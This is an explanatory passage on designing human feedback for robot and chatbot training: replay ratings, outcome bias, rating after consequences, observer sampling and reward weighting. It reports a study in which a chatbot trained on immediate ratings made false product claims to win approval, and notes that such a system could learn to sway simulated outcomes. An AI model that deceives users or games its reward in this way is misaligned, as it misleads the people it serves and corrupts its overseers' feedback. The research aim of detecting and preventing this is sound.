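A cook who rates a replay after closing is no longer busy and can pause the recording. *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues, 2023) showed that rating a replay is practical. A robot photographer took pictures of forty people, told them jokes and sometimes turned its camera away from them. The participants then watched recordings and rated each of the robot's actions for skill, social appropriateness and entertainment.

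People found it easier to remember what had happened when they rated the robot after every photo than when they waited until after three (average difficulty 2.08 versus 3.15 on a seven-point scale). Rating after every photo may have disrupted the session slightly more, but the difference just missed statistical significance. The totals of people's ratings of single actions correlated at 0.63 to 0.68 with their overall ratings after each photo, so the ratings of single actions were not just whims. The study had no live ratings or observers for comparison, so it doesn't show that replays make feedback more accurate.

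Replays can also add errors. *CORAE* (2023), which describes a tool for rating recorded interactions, notes that people may find it hard to forget what happened later. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites evidence that video replays increase hindsight bias, perhaps because they make it easy to see how one event led to the next. *K-EmoCon, a multimodal sensor dataset for continuous emotion recognition in naturalistic conversations* (2020) warns that people who watch their own faces may start to judge themselves as an observer would, and suggests that footage from a head-mounted camera might have been more natural. Such footage would also suit a cook, especially if the clip stopped before the ending.

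### Separate questions about the robot and the result

If the only question is "How did it go?", a cook who is annoyed about a late pizza can express that only through the robot's score. Asking separately about the robot's action and the team's result could reduce this error and make it easier to assign credit and blame. Rating the result may still influence how the cook rates the robot (a halo effect), so it makes sense to ask about the robot first.

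The evidence for this is indirect. Nobes and colleagues (2023) found that when an accident had a bad outcome, people blamed the person responsible more and judged their behavior more wrong, mainly because the outcome made the person seem more negligent. The outcome also strongly and directly affected how much people wanted to punish the person. So an outcome can affect answers to some questions about an event more than others. A thumbs-down that will change how a robot acts is arguably more like a punishment than an opinion, and if so, outcomes would affect it especially strongly. No experiment appears to have compared asking one question with asking two in a joint task.

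Asking two questions takes longer than asking one, but asking them together about each action saves time. In the photography study, people who answered all three questions about an action before moving to the next took 279 seconds on average, compared with 427 seconds for those who went through the whole recording once for each question.

### Rating after the consequences

Raters sometimes need to know what happened after the conversation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a chatbot that advises shoppers, who can't see all of a product's features. If a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, a chatbot that falsely says a model has it may get a good rating at the end of the conversation and a bad one when the television arrives.

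The researchers trained one chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater learned whether the purchase had met the customer's need. A language model played the customers and raters and simulated the consequences. Then 200 real people, each with an assigned need, tried one of the two chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after consequences |
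|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the consequences | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots equally well until they found out what they had bought. This is strong evidence that the timing of ratings can matter, at least for a simple purchase that either meets a need or doesn't. Liang and colleagues warn that a simple simulation may not be enough for longer chains of events. The simulation also must not rely on the chatbot's claims about the product, or the chatbot could learn to influence the simulated result as well as the customer.

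This differs from the advice to hide the ending because the two endings provide different information. The television reveals a false claim that the customer couldn't check, while a waiter who happens to step backwards reveals little about the robot's judgment. A developer should show raters consequences they couldn't have foreseen from what they saw, and hide outcomes that depended on luck where possible. If both matter, raters could see the results of many simulated attempts. A single collision would make the short cut look reckless, but seeing one collision in 200 crossings would let raters judge the risk.

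### Using observers to interpret silence

Observers can also help when cooks rarely press a button. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 fetches and gets 40 approvals and 10 complaints. If cooks respond to good and bad fetches equally often, 80% of the fetches were good. If they respond to 10% of good fetches and under 2% of bad ones, only 40% were good. If they respond to about 4% of good fetches and 20% of bad ones, 95% were good. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes this problem as two equations with three unknowns, which here are the share of good fetches and the response rates for good and bad ones.

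An observer who rates a random sample of fetches makes it possible to estimate what share of the good and bad ones the cooks reported. If 90 of 100 randomly chosen fetches were good, then about 900 of all 1,000 were good and 100 were bad, so the cooks reported about 4% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. The program can then count each approval as about 25 good fetches and each complaint as about 10 bad ones. This works only if the observer judges fetches as the cook would, which is a reasonable assumption for a wrong ingredient but less so for standing too close.

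### Dividing the reward

Instead of asking both sources the same question, a developer can ask each about what it knows best. The cook can rate how comfortable the robot is to work with, and an observer can check for spills and count the pizzas. The reward then has two parts:

R = R_observer + w × R_cook

The considerate robot gives the cook 1 point of comfort and has a penalty of 0.6 for each lost pizza. It is the better choice when w is above 0.6 if it loses one pizza, and above 1.2 if it loses two. With w = 1, the restaurant gives up one pizza for the cook's comfort but not two. The cook should rate only comfort here, because an overall rating would include the cook's dislike of losing pizzas and count part of that loss twice.

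Neither source can determine w, because w expresses how much the cook's comfort should count relative to other people's interests. Raj cites an argument that combining conflicting feedback is a problem of social choice, the field that studies how groups should make decisions when their members disagree.

Developers can also set this weight without noticing. If a program pools 9,000 comparisons from observers with 1,000 from cooks, the observers get most of the influence because their feedback was easier to collect. A wrong β can also shift the weight. If the program assumes a β of 1 for a rushed cook whose β is 0.5, it estimates only half the actual improvement in comfort. With w = 1, the considerate robot that loses one pizza then scores 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the robot learns to crowd the cook. Deliberately giving less weight to feedback that seems biased is also a value judgment, and Horter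 and colleagues acknowledge that it risks paternalism.

Metz and colleagues point out that a true reward may not exist when people can judge a result only by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences. A cook can misremember how comfortable the evening was, but an observer who thinks the cook shouldn't mind being crowded is judging something other than the cook's comfort. Averaging that opinion into the cook's rating would make the rating a worse measure of that comfort.
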